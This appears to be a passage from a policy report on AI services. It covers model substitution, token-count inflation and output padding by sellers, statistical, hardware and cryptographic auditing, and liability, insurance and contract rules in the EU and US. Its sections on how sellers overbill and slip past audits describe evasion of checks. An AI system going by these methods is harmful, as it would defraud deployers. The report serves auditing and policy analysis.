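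Without changing the model, the seller could earn the same $500 by overstating the token count by 5%. This is even harder to notice because the text doesn't change.

### Why paying per token rewards false counts

The same text can be split into tokens in many ways. In an example from Artola Velasco and colleagues, a user asks for the oldest city in the world and the model answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The seller reports four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charges twice as much for the same word.

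The seller's profit is the price per token times the number of tokens it reports, minus the cost of the tokens the model actually generated. That cost is fixed once the model has answered, so each extra token the seller reports adds its full price to the profit. Competition may make overreporting worse, because a dishonest seller can advertise a price 20% below an honest rival's, report 25% more tokens, and earn the same amount per answer while looking cheaper.

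One possible defence is to make sellers publish the probability that the model gave to each token, so that customers can challenge an implausible split of the text into tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible split is computationally hard, but in their experiments a simple shortcut still let sellers overcharge. With a small Llama model set to choose its words more randomly than usual, the overcharge reached 11.2% under a loose standard of plausibility and 0.28% under a strict one.

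They propose charging per character. A seller can report any token as a string of single characters. If the two versions had different prices, the seller would gain by reporting the more expensive one. The price of a token must therefore equal the sum of the prices of its characters. If all characters cost the same, the bill is the number of characters times a fixed price, and the customer can check it by counting them.

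A seller converts its token price to a character price by multiplying it by the average number of tokens per character. At four characters per token, $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters. The seller's margin then varies from answer to answer. In an experiment with the same Llama model, a seller that used to earn 20% on every answer still made a profit on 92.4% of them. The loss-making answers tended to be in languages other than English, where each token covers fewer characters.

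Charging per character does not address model substitution. A deployer also can't count characters it never sees, such as hidden reasoning that a service bills for. And a seller can raise the bill by making the genuine model wordier, even if it counts every character correctly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tested five ways of doing this on four open models. Each method made answers more than ten times longer on average, while accuracy fell by only about two percentage points overall.

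Chen and colleagues then sent 40 requests to each of 15 commercial services and found signs of padding at seven. They stress that this doesn't prove manipulation, because they could not see how the services had configured their models. A fixed price per finished task would remove the reward for padding, but the seller would then save money by having the model do less work.

### What researchers found at gateways and resellers

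A gateway offers many developers' models through a single account. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten gateways. They first put 55 questions to 24 models through the developers' own services and trained software to recognize each model from its answers. The software attributed 97% of the answers from the official GPT-5 service to GPT-5. At the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%.

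They also checked the gateways' bills for GPT-4o. Eight gateways charged exactly what their published prices and reported token counts implied, while two overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%. But a bill can match the reported count even if that count is inflated. One of the eight reported about 365,000 output tokens in a test where the official service reported 201,000. The bill can't show whether the gateway miscounted, served another model or made GPT-4o write longer answers.

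In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer leading models in countries where the developers don't sell them. They searched researchers' published code and found 17 such services, which had been used in 187 academic papers. They then tested eight models at each of three popular services. A fingerprinting program sent each service a set of questions and looked for the known model with the most similar answers.

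Eleven of the 24 models failed the test. Two services claimed to sell GPT-5, but their answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. False alarms are unlikely to explain so many failures, because the test wrongly flagged 3% of the honest services that Zhang and colleagues had set up themselves. At that rate, testing 24 models would produce less than one false alarm on average.

In four of the eleven cases, however, the answers matched a newer or larger model from the same family as the one advertised, which doesn't look like a way to save money. Price did not predict how much accuracy a service lost, so customers couldn't protect themselves by paying more.

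Casual checks can miss a substituted model. The model one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 43% and the real GPT-4o-mini scored 45%. The difference was clear only on competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14%.

The largest drop in accuracy was in a model that passed the fingerprint test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of medical licensing exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers served the genuine model but switched off or sharply limited its reasoning to save money.

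These results cover three resellers over a few months of 2025, and the tests can't show intent. Unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17 services in the survey, and four have since closed. A bank that buys directly from a developer is much safer because it has a contract with a known company it can sue.

### Why mistakes look like cheating

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of its Kimi models, so any company can host them. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains why Moonshot built a tool for checking those hosts. Users kept reporting strange test scores for one of its models. Moonshot traced many of these to wrong decoding settings, which control how a model picks its next word. It then compared several hosts with its own service and found that large differences were widespread.

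The tool checks whether a host obeys the required settings, then tests the model on images, long mathematical answers and the use of other software. Long answers reveal faults that short ones don't, including damage from *quantization*, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors (GPUs) each. Moonshot competes with the hosts it tests. Its announcement gives no results for individual hosts, so outsiders can't yet judge how large the differences are.

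A deployer cannot tell from poor text alone whether the host chose the wrong settings by accident or cut corners on purpose. Some mistakes save the host money, which gives it little reason to look for them, so the distinction is blurred even inside the host. The host can also skimp on careful set-up, because the deployer does not see that work. A contract that pays for measured quality, like the statistical contracts described earlier, avoids the question of intent because the host loses money for poor quality either way.

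Tests can also flag harmless differences. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, and their test flagged 14 of them. They attribute these results to differences in quantization and in the low-level software that runs the model. Such a test can show that two services differ, but a deployer still has to find out whether the difference matters.

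### How a black-box test works

A black-box test uses only the text that a service returns. The tester compares this text with output from a reference, a version of the model known to be genuine. If the model is open, the tester can run the reference itself. To check a reseller of a closed model, it can use the developer's own service as the reference. But if the developer quietly changes the model on its own service, an outsider can only compare the new answers with old ones.

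The tester starts with the *null hypothesis* that the seller is honest and calculates how unusual the answers would be if that were true. Suppose that, by some measure, 1% of the genuine model's answers are odd and 30% of a substitute's are. In 200 requests, an honest seller returns two odd answers on average, while a seller that uses the substitute for 10% of requests returns about eight. The tester must decide how many odd answers justify flagging the seller.

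| Requests | Odd answers needed for a flag | False alarms | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 14% | 95% |
| 200 | 6 | 1.6% | 80% |
| 100 | 4 | 1.8% | 55% |

A *false alarm* occurs when the test flags an honest seller, and *power* is the chance that it flags this dishonest one. Raising the threshold reduces both. To get both few false alarms and high power, the tester has to send more requests. Rarer substitution also takes more requests to detect. According to Zhang, Zhang and Qin, halving the share of substituted answers roughly doubles the number needed.

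Honest sellers differ too, so a single reference isn't enough. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian et al., 2026) presents a three-step test for open models that allows for these differences.

1. The tester runs the genuine model over each returned answer and measures how surprising the model finds each token. It subtracts the surprise that the model would expect on average, adds up the differences, and divides by their typical spread. A genuine answer usually scores near zero.
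2. The tester adjusts the assumed *temperature*, a setting for how freely the model chooses its words, until the scores balance around zero. This mostly cancels the effect of an honest seller's settings, which shift all the answers together. Answers from another model still stand out.
3. The tester counts the answers that score above 3. It flags the seller if the count exceeds a threshold based on simulations of honest sellers with 16 to 19 different configurations. The threshold is high enough that false alarms stay at or below about 5% under every one of them.

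With 200 requests, the thresholds were between 5 and 8 answers. Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 services that appeared to be honest, and it flagged each one in at most 6.9% of audits. They then mixed in real answers from other models. When these made up 10% of the answers, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

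The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. The test detected it 33% of the time when answers were short. When the previous release came from its developer's own platform and answers were long, the detection rate never rose above 7%, even when a quarter of the answers were substitutes. However, the deployer may also lose less from this swap because the two models are so similar.

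The results also depend on which configurations the test counts as honest. One version, which left out settings that discourage a model from repeating itself, flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits. The full version still flagged one host, which openly adds its own instructions to every request, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones.

A deployer should be careful about accusing a seller. Suppose one seller in twenty substitutes models, and a test catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of honest sellers. Only 46% of the sellers it flags are guilty. Among sellers also flagged by a second, independent test, 93% are guilty. But repeating the same test doesn't help if an honest seller fails because of an unusual setting, since it will fail every time.

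Cheap tests can still change a seller's incentives. In the example at the start of this section, the seller earns $500 a month by substituting one answer in ten. If a monthly test catches this 80% of the time and the deployer then leaves, the seller's expected loss is $3,200 for each month of lost business, which is 80% of its profit from that customer. Cheaper audits also reduced cheating in the inspection game, and these tests cost only a few cents. But sellers can adapt to a test they know about, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

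### Auditing token counts over time

Frequent testing produces more false alarms. A deployer that runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week has a 93% chance of wrongly flagging an honest seller at least once in a year. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) solves this problem for token counts with a test that the auditor can check after every answer.

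The auditor keeps a running score, *M*, that starts at 1. After each answer, it updates the score:

new *M* = old *M* × (1 + λ*E*).

*E* is the number of tokens the seller reported minus an estimate of the average number the model would use to write the same text. The weight λ is a small number that the auditor chooses in advance. The auditor flags the seller if *M* exceeds 20.

If the seller is honest, *E* averages zero and the score *M* behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20, however long the audit continues. If the seller overcounts, *M* grows exponentially. With λ = 0.07 and exactly three extra tokens in every answer, *M* grows by 21% with each answer and passes 20 at the sixteenth. With one extra token per answer, it takes 45 answers.

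Real estimates vary from answer to answer, which can delay detection. In simulations with Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, the audit detected overcounting after fewer than about 70 answers. It raised no false alarms in 150 audits of an honest seller for each of three models. It can also use saved bills, so a seller can't avoid detection by starting to bill honestly when the audit begins.

The auditor needs the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token. It can calculate these itself if the model is open, but for a closed model the developer has to grant access, perhaps because a regulator requires it. The audit also checks only the token count, so it would not catch padding.

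### Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs

A seller can offer stronger evidence of its honesty than a black-box test. With *hardware attestation*, a chip holds a secret key from its manufacturer and uses it to sign a statement of which program and model file it has loaded. The deployer checks the signature and compares the file's *hash*, a short code computed from its contents, with the expected one. If the statement also covers the instructions and decoding settings, it can rule out the kind of faulty set-up Moonshot found.

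Attestation requires suitable chips, a cooperative seller and trust in the manufacturer. A reseller can't offer it unless the company that runs the model does. Zhu, Yin and colleagues found in 2024 that attestation slowed most typical requests on Nvidia's H100 chips by less than 7%. For the deployer in the example, that would raise the seller's monthly running costs of $6,000 by at most about $420.

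A *cryptographic proof* can show which model produced an answer without requiring trust in a chip. The seller publishes a code that commits it to one set of weights, then proves mathematically that those weights produced a given answer, without revealing them. This suits closed models, but the proof is slow to compute. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. If the chip costs $2 an hour, that is up to $0.50 for an answer that might sell for half a cent. Newer systems are probably faster, but a proof would have to be about a hundred times cheaper than that to cost no more than the answer.

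The deployer doesn't need a proof of every answer, though. Suppose the seller commits to all its answers and the deployer then picks 30 at random for the seller to prove. If one answer in ten came from a substitute model, there would be a 96% chance that the seller couldn't prove at least one of the 30. The proofs would cost $15, and the check wouldn't falsely flag an honest seller.

| Check | What it needs | What it can establish | Cost |
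|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box test | A genuine reference | Statistical evidence of a difference | Cents, plus minutes of computing |
| Hardware attestation | Special chips and the seller's cooperation | Which program and model file the chip loaded | A few percent of running costs |
| Cryptographic proof | The seller's cooperation | That the committed weights produced an answer | About $0.50 per answer in the example |

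### Why safety effort is harder to test

A deployer can test a model's identity by comparing it with a genuine copy. The deployer can't use a comparison to find out what a developer's skipped safety tests would have changed, because the version the developer would have released after running those tests doesn't exist.

Some results of safety work are visible in ordinary use. A deployer can send a model several hundred harmful requests and count how many it fulfils, and should do this through the same service its customers will use. On one such test, Gemini 2.5 Flash received a harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google's own service but only about 0.67 through the resellers Zhang and colleagues examined. A researcher who had tested it through a reseller would have underestimated the risk of the official model.

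Rare failures provide much less evidence. In the report's main worked example, the deployer needed thirteen years without a failure to be 95% confident that the developer was doing the safety work. Deployers could learn faster by pooling their records, but a flaw in a shared model may affect many of them at once, and those failures would then provide little more evidence than a single failure.

Attestation can't show how much safety work a developer did, because a chip signs the same statement whether the developer tested the model for a year or not at all. But it can make an audit more useful. Once an auditor has investigated the safety work, it can publish the hash of the model it examined, and every deployer can then use attestation to confirm that it is running that model.

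## Liability, contract caps and insurance

When skipped safety work leads to a failure, the law decides who must compensate the people harmed, and the contract between the developer and the deployer often shifts that cost from one company to the other. Making one company pay gives it a reason to prevent failures but weakens the other company's incentive to do so.

### Who should pay for an undetected error

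*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026, revised from a 2025 working paper) studies this problem for AI errors that look convincing. Suppose the deployer is a clinic that can either prescribe an established medicine or operate. The medicine never does harm but earns the clinic nothing extra. An operation earns it *V*, but does harm worth *H* if the patient turns out to be unsuitable, which happens with probability *q*.

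The clinic can ask an AI system first. The system's accuracy, ρ, is the chance that its advice rests on sound information, in which case the advice is right. Otherwise the advice is no better than a coin toss. The developer can pay to raise ρ above a publicly known starting level, but the clinic cannot see whether it did. If the system recommends operating, the clinic can pay *k* for a check, which exposes unsound advice with probability *m*.

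Let *q* = 0.4, *H* = 10, *m* = 0.5, *V* = 3 and *k* = 0.1. Operating without advice would lose 1 on average, so the clinic operates only if the system recommends it. An operation then does harm if the patient is unsuitable, the advice is unsound and the coin toss favours operating. The chance of this is *q*(1 − ρ)/2, or 10% at an accuracy (ρ) of 50%, and checking halves it.

If the clinic is liable, it receives the benefit of operating and pays for both the checks and the harm. The best choice for the clinic is therefore also the best overall, and it checks exactly when checking is worth the cost. With these numbers, it doesn't use a system that is less than 15% accurate. It checks the advice of systems that are between 15% and 77% accurate, and follows the advice of more accurate ones without checking.

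The developer, however, invests nothing, because investment would only add to its costs. The clinic can't see the extra accuracy and so won't pay more for it, and the developer doesn't pay for the harm.

If the developer is liable instead, it expects to pay *qH*(1 − ρ)/2 when the clinic follows the advice unchecked. It therefore raises accuracy until the cost of a little more, per unit of ρ, equals

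*qH*/2 = 2 if the clinic does not check, and

(1 − *m*)*qH*/2 = 1 if it does.

Human checks catch half of the harmful recommendations, so the developer saves only half as much by preventing them. If the checks caught 80%, the developer's incentive would fall to 0.4, so better human oversight can lead to a less accurate system.

Even an incentive of 2 is slightly too small. A more accurate system also helps the clinic find more patients who would benefit from an operation, which is worth another 0.3 per unit of accuracy. The developer ignores this gain because it can't charge for accuracy that the clinic doesn't see.

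### Why the best rule may change as accuracy improves

Making the developer liable also removes the clinic's financial reason to check the AI's recommendations. A clinic that earns 3 from each operation and never pays for harm will follow every recommendation to operate. Liability can therefore give either the deployer a reason to check or the developer a reason to invest in safety, but not both.

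Suppose that raising accuracy by *x* percentage points costs 0.002*x*². A liable developer whose customer doesn't check then raises accuracy by 5 points, which costs 0.05. The table compares the two rules. The total gain is what the two companies earn together after compensating patients in full.

| Starting accuracy | Total gain, deployer liable | Total gain, developer liable | Chance of harm, deployer liable | Chance of harm, developer liable |
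|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.516 | 0.485 | 6% | 11% |
| 70% | 1.128 | 1.175 | 3% | 5% |
| 90% | 1.570 | 1.635 | 2% | 1% |

Deployer liability gives the larger total when the system's starting accuracy is below about 52%, and developer liability gives the larger total when it is above that. When a system is often wrong, the clinic's checks are too valuable to lose. As the system improves, checks catch fewer errors, and they also lead the clinic to turn away some patients it could have treated safely. Above 77%, even a liable clinic stops checking, so making it liable achieves nothing that developer liability would not.

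De Chiara and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Deployer liability can be better only if checking is worthwhile at the starting level of accuracy, and above some level of accuracy developer liability is always better. They conclude that the best rule may change as the technology advances. But judging rules by total gain has a drawback, because it assumes that money fully makes up for patients' injuries. In the middle row of the table, at 70%, developer liability produces more wealth but also leads to more injured patients.

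The two rules conflict only because the clinic cannot see the developer's investment. If accuracy were public, the developer could charge for it, and making the deployer liable would lead both companies to act efficiently. Reliable audits and published test results could therefore strengthen the case for deployer liability.

### The deployer's reputation and conditional liability

A clinic that injures a patient also loses reputation, no matter who pays the damages. De Chiara and colleagues call this loss *d*. When the developer is liable, the clinic never checks if *qd* is less than *V*, which in the example means *d* is below 7.5. If *d* is 10, the clinic checks systems with an accuracy between 15% and 77%, the same range as if it had to pay the damages itself.

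The clinic still doesn't do the ideal amount of checking. Each injury now causes a total loss of 20, including the harm to the clinic's reputation. A clinic that bore the whole loss would avoid systems below 43% and check those between 43% and 95%. Under developer liability, the clinic uses some systems it should avoid and trusts others it should still check.

A clinic's stronger concern for its reputation can even reduce the developer's investment, because the clinic may refuse any system below a certain accuracy. If the developer's own incentives would not lead it to reach that accuracy, the clinic doesn't buy and the developer doesn't invest.

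Under *conditional liability*, the developer pays if the deployer checked the advice, and otherwise the deployer pays. Checking therefore protects the clinic from lawsuits as well as protecting patients. In the example with no reputation at stake, the clinic would check systems that are up to 95% accurate, although checking costs more than it is worth above 77%. If the system is so accurate that the clinic doesn't check, the developer is not liable and again has no reason to invest.

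Conditional liability also requires evidence of what the clinic's check found. If a court can tell only that the clinic ran the check, the clinic could discover an error, operate anyway and leave the developer to pay. Records of human review would therefore have to include the reviewer's conclusion.

A court could instead divide the damages, which would give each company part of the incentive. It couldn't give both companies the full incentive, for the same reason that no division of losses worked in the teams result. De Chiara and colleagues also assume that both companies can pay in full, and they leave out contracts that shift the cost from one company to the other. In practice, contracts usually limit how much of the cost can be shifted.

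### What a liability cap does

A *liability cap* is a contract clause that limits how much one party can recover from the other. In the report's main worked example, the developer will spend 2 on safety work that lowers the chance of a failure from 25% to 5% only if it faces a penalty of at least 10 for a failure. Suppose the deployer pays 5 a year, the most that a model with the safety work is worth to it, and the developer must cover the deployer's loss of 20 up to the cap.

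| Cap | Most the developer can owe | Expected cost of skipping the work | Does it do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month's fees | 0.42 | 0.08 | No |
| One year's fees | 5 | 1 | No |
| Two years' fees | 10 | 2 | Only just |
| No cap | 20 | 4 | Yes |

With a cap of one year's fees, skipping the work saves the developer 2 and adds 0.20 × 5 = 1 to its expected damages. The deployer can foresee this, so it won't pay 5 for the model. Without the work, the deployment is worth 1 plus the damages the deployer expects to recover. If the cap equals the fee *P*, the deployer pays at most 1 + 0.25*P*, so the highest possible fee is about 1.33. At that fee the cap is also 1.33, and skipping the work adds only about 0.27 to the developer's expected damages. Tying the cap to the fee therefore makes distrust worse, because a deployer that expects little safety work pays less, which lowers the cap.

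Developers have good reasons to want liability caps. A flaw in a shared model can hit all its deployers at once. If fifty deployers each pay 5 and each lose 20, a developer without a cap collects 250 in fees and owes 1,000. The deployer also decides how much is at stake, for instance by letting a chatbot approve refunds without human review. Full cover would also discourage deployers from doing their own checks.

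A cap that rises when the developer is at fault would meet some of these concerns. Suppose the cap is 5 but rises to 10 if an investigation after a failure shows that the developer skipped the agreed work. If investigations detect skipped work 80% of the time, a careful developer expects to pay 0.25 a year and a careless one expects to pay 0.25 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5) = 2.25. The difference of 2 is just enough to make the work worthwhile, and a careful developer never owes more than 5.

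### What AI vendors' contracts contain

The best-known figures on these clauses come from TermScout, a company that rates how fair technology contracts are. *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, Mack's guide from Stanford's CodeX centre, compares AI vendors' contracts with those for other online software.

| Clause | AI vendors | Other online software |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
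| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Covers outsiders' intellectual property claims | 33% | not given |

AI vendors cap their liability only slightly more often than other software companies do. The difference in warranties is much larger and may matter more to deployers. A deployer usually has to show that the vendor broke a promise before it can recover anything, so a generous cap is of little use if the vendor promised nothing about how the product performs.

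Mack reports that vendors argue rigid warranties are hard to honour because AI is probabilistic. Vendors could instead warrant a maximum failure rate on an agreed set of tests, as in the statistical contracts described earlier, and give the deployer a credit if the model does worse.

The figures have serious limits. Mack describes the contracts as "a sampling" and does not give their number or dates. It is unclear whether the terms were standard or negotiated, and a large bank would probably negotiate better terms than a small firm. The sample includes many kinds of AI vendor, so the figures may not apply to the few companies that build the most capable models.

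Mack also gives no cap amounts, so this source does not support the often repeated claim that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability at one month's fees. The amount matters because a cap of two years' fees can be high enough to make safety work worthwhile, while a cap of one month's fees is close to no liability.

The last row of the table concerns indemnities. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over its AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise encourages customers to adopt the product and commits the developer to preventing infringement, since the developer will bear the cost. The same reasoning would apply to an indemnity for injuries or financial losses.

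### Firms that cannot pay

Even without a cap, a company can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* if it has too little money to compensate the people it might harm. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that large companies can be judgment-proof too if a possible disaster is big enough.

Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 0.1% risk each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The average harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay only $10 million of it. A precaution that costs $100 million and halves the risk would save society $500 million a year but the developer only $5 million, so the developer would turn it down however strict the law.

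In 1990, the economist T. Randolph Beard described a small effect in the other direction. When a poor company spends money on safety, it can no longer lose that money in court. In the worked example, a company with assets of *A*, all of which it would lose after a failure, expects to lose 0.25*A* without the work. With the work, it spends 2 and then expects to lose 0.05 × (*A* − 2). It does the work if *A* is at least 9.5, instead of the 10 that a simple penalty would require. Trout notes that this effect fades as accidents become rarer, so it does little to prevent catastrophes.

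The main concern is that firms take more risks when they cannot pay for the damage, and evidence from polluting industries supports it. Trout cites a 1990 study by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins and a 2019 study of drilling by Judson Boomhower, which both found strong signs of this behavior. Boomhower also found that compulsory insurance improved outcomes.

### When insurance makes developers more careful

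Insurance can weaken the effect of liability because an insured company no longer pays for its own failures. If an insurer covers the developer's whole loss of 20 and cannot see the safety work, the premium is the same with or without the work, so the developer saves 2 by skipping it. The insurer expects this and charges at least 5, the average loss without the work.

Insurers can avoid this outcome in several ways. An insurer that can inspect the work can charge a careful developer 1 and a careless one 5, and the difference of 4 makes the work worthwhile. An insurer that can't inspect it can leave the developer to pay the first 10 of any loss, which equals the minimum penalty. Trout adds that insurers can require certain safety practices, investigate claims and refuse to pay when a customer broke the terms.

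These methods at best restore the incentive that the developer would have had without insurance. Trout argues that insurance makes a company *more* careful only if something else was already distorting its choices. Inability to pay is the standard case. Take a start-up with assets of 4:

| | Does the work | Skips the work |
|---|---|---|
| Without insurance | 2 + 5% × 2 = 2.1 | 25% × 4 = 1 |
| With full insurance and inspections | 2 + 1 = 3 | 5 |

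The start-up does the safety work only if it is insured, because the premium makes it pay in advance for harm that it could never afford afterwards. But being careless and uninsured costs it only 1, so it won't buy insurance unless the law requires it. Such a law would also drive out any start-up that can't earn at least 3 from its product, including some with useful products.

Insurers can also pay for research that no single company wants to fund. Car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Each AI developer bears the full cost of its safety research while rivals share the benefit, so an insurer that covers several developers has more reason to fund that research. An insurer can also vouch for a developer's warranty, since the insurer has its own money at risk.

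Insurance has a mixed record, however. Trout describes insurers that charged too little to win customers, encouraged box-ticking, or helped policyholders hide information that might have been used against them in court. Trout expects insurance to help most with rare disasters that harm outsiders and least with small accidents that harm a product's own customers, because competition and reputation already give companies reason to be careful there.

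Those disasters are also the hardest to insure. An insurer that covers fifty unrelated deployers, each with a 5% chance each year of losing 20, pays 50 a year on average and more than 120 in only about 1% of years. If all fifty use the same model and fail together, the average is still 50, but the insurer needs 1,000 available for a year when they fail. Insurers also have few past accidents from which to set premiums for a new technology.

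Trout recommends compulsory insurance for developers of the most capable models, covering only catastrophic risks and preferably provided by one specialized insurer or a *mutual*, an insurer its policyholders own together. The proposal would bar developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary that covers nobody else, because the risk would stay inside the company. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, although it did not fund the research. The proposal depends on developers being liable, since they have no reason to insure against harms the law doesn't make them pay for.

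### European law in December 2026

Europe's main new rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. They apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and member states must write them into national law by 9 December, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

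The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A deployer that sells an AI product under its own name counts as the manufacturer. The developer of a defective component can also be liable, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either company. A deployer that substantially changes a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes the manufacturer of the changed version.

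Several provisions address hidden safety work. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut either presumption, which gives a developer a reason to test its products and keep records. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by its software updates, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

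But the directive does little for deployers' own losses. It compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use solely for work. A travel agency whose chatbot drives away customers can claim nothing under it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) also says that the directive doesn't cover lost money, and reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses from its AI agent.

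Contracts cannot limit what an injured person recovers, but they may determine which company finally pays, because the directive leaves claims between companies largely to national law. Suppose a patient recovers 20 from a deployer whose contract caps the developer's liability at 5. If the cap is valid, the deployer bears the other 15, and the developer's incentive to be careful is as weak as before unless it expects patients to sue it directly. The directive also lets a small software company agree with the manufacturer in advance that it will repay nothing, which protects start-ups from ruin but removes much of their incentive to be careful.

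The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, regulates companies' conduct and relies on fines instead of compensation. As adopted in 2024, it requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on those models. The supplier of a component for a *high-risk* system, such as one that screens job applicants, must agree in writing to provide the information and access that the system's provider needs. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions, arrange human oversight and monitor the system. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially changes it, takes on the provider's duties.

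Many of these duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026. The delay also affects liability, because under the Product Liability Directive a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, and fewer such rules currently apply to high-risk systems.

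The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act is enough. One Green member wants a law that also covers testing and development. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes a debate about harm that AI agents cause before their release. The Product Liability Directive leaves a gap for such harm, because a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service.

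### State rules in the United States

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) divides duties between developers and deployers more explicitly than any other American law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers automated systems that influence important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what kinds of data they used to train it, what its known limitations are and how to monitor it, and must report important updates. Deployers must tell people that they use such a system and explain any unfavourable decision within 30 days. People can then have errors in their data corrected and, where commercially reasonable, ask a human to review the decision.

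The law is weaker than the one it replaces. It drops the earlier act's duty of care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Developers now have to disclose what they know about a system's limits, but they don't have to find out more. A developer that expects bad results therefore still has a reason not to test, as described in the section on signals.

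Under Colorado's new law on automated decision-making, if a decision breaks the state's anti-discrimination law, courts divide the fault between the developer and the deployer according to their responsibility. The developer is not liable if the deployer used the system in a way the developer did not intend, advertise or agree to, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation*. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology* adds that the new law doesn't expand the cases in which a victim can collect full compensation from one company. A victim may therefore lose part of the compensation if one company is bankrupt, whereas under the European directive the other company would have to pay it.

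Colorado also restricts indemnity clauses. Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* quotes a clause that makes an indemnity "contrary to public policy and void" if it protects a company from liability for its own discrimination. A developer with strong bargaining power therefore can't shift that liability to its customers. The rule doesn't cover other losses, such as those from a chatbot's bad travel advice.

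The law entirely exempts a general-purpose chatbot if nobody markets or sets it up for important decisions and its usage policy forbids using it for them. A usage policy can therefore protect the developer legally, even if the developer rarely checks whether deployers follow it.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties. The detailed rules were still in draft at a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) complains that companies have only an informal assurance that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

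California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but cover fewer systems. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only when a system makes an important decision without meaningful human involvement, and only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue. These businesses must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human. The duties fall on deployers, so they affect developers mainly through the contract terms that deployers demand.

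Other states focus on the developers of the most capable models. AI Law Tracker lists New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for such models, as taking effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a law requiring yearly audits by an independent third party, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). Such audits could give courts and insurers evidence about safety work, which they would otherwise have to judge from failures.

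## Trust and reputation in repeated dealings

A deployer that buys repeatedly from the same developer can respond to poor safety work by paying less next time or by leaving, without having to prove anything in court. Economists call an informal agreement that rests on the value of future business a *relational contract*. Such an agreement can discipline even a developer that is too poor to pay a penalty or has capped its liability, because the developer could lose future profits.

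### How much the future must be worth

Suppose the developer in the main worked example can charge the deployer the full value of the model. While the deployer trusts the developer, the developer charges 5 a year, spends 2 on the safety work and earns 3. If it secretly skips the work, it earns 5 that year. Once the deployer stops trusting it, the price drops to 1, the developer stops doing the work, and it earns 1 a year.

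Let δ be the value today of a dollar that the developer will earn next year. Suppose the deployer always finds out afterwards if the developer skipped the work, and then never trusts it again. The developer keeps doing the work if

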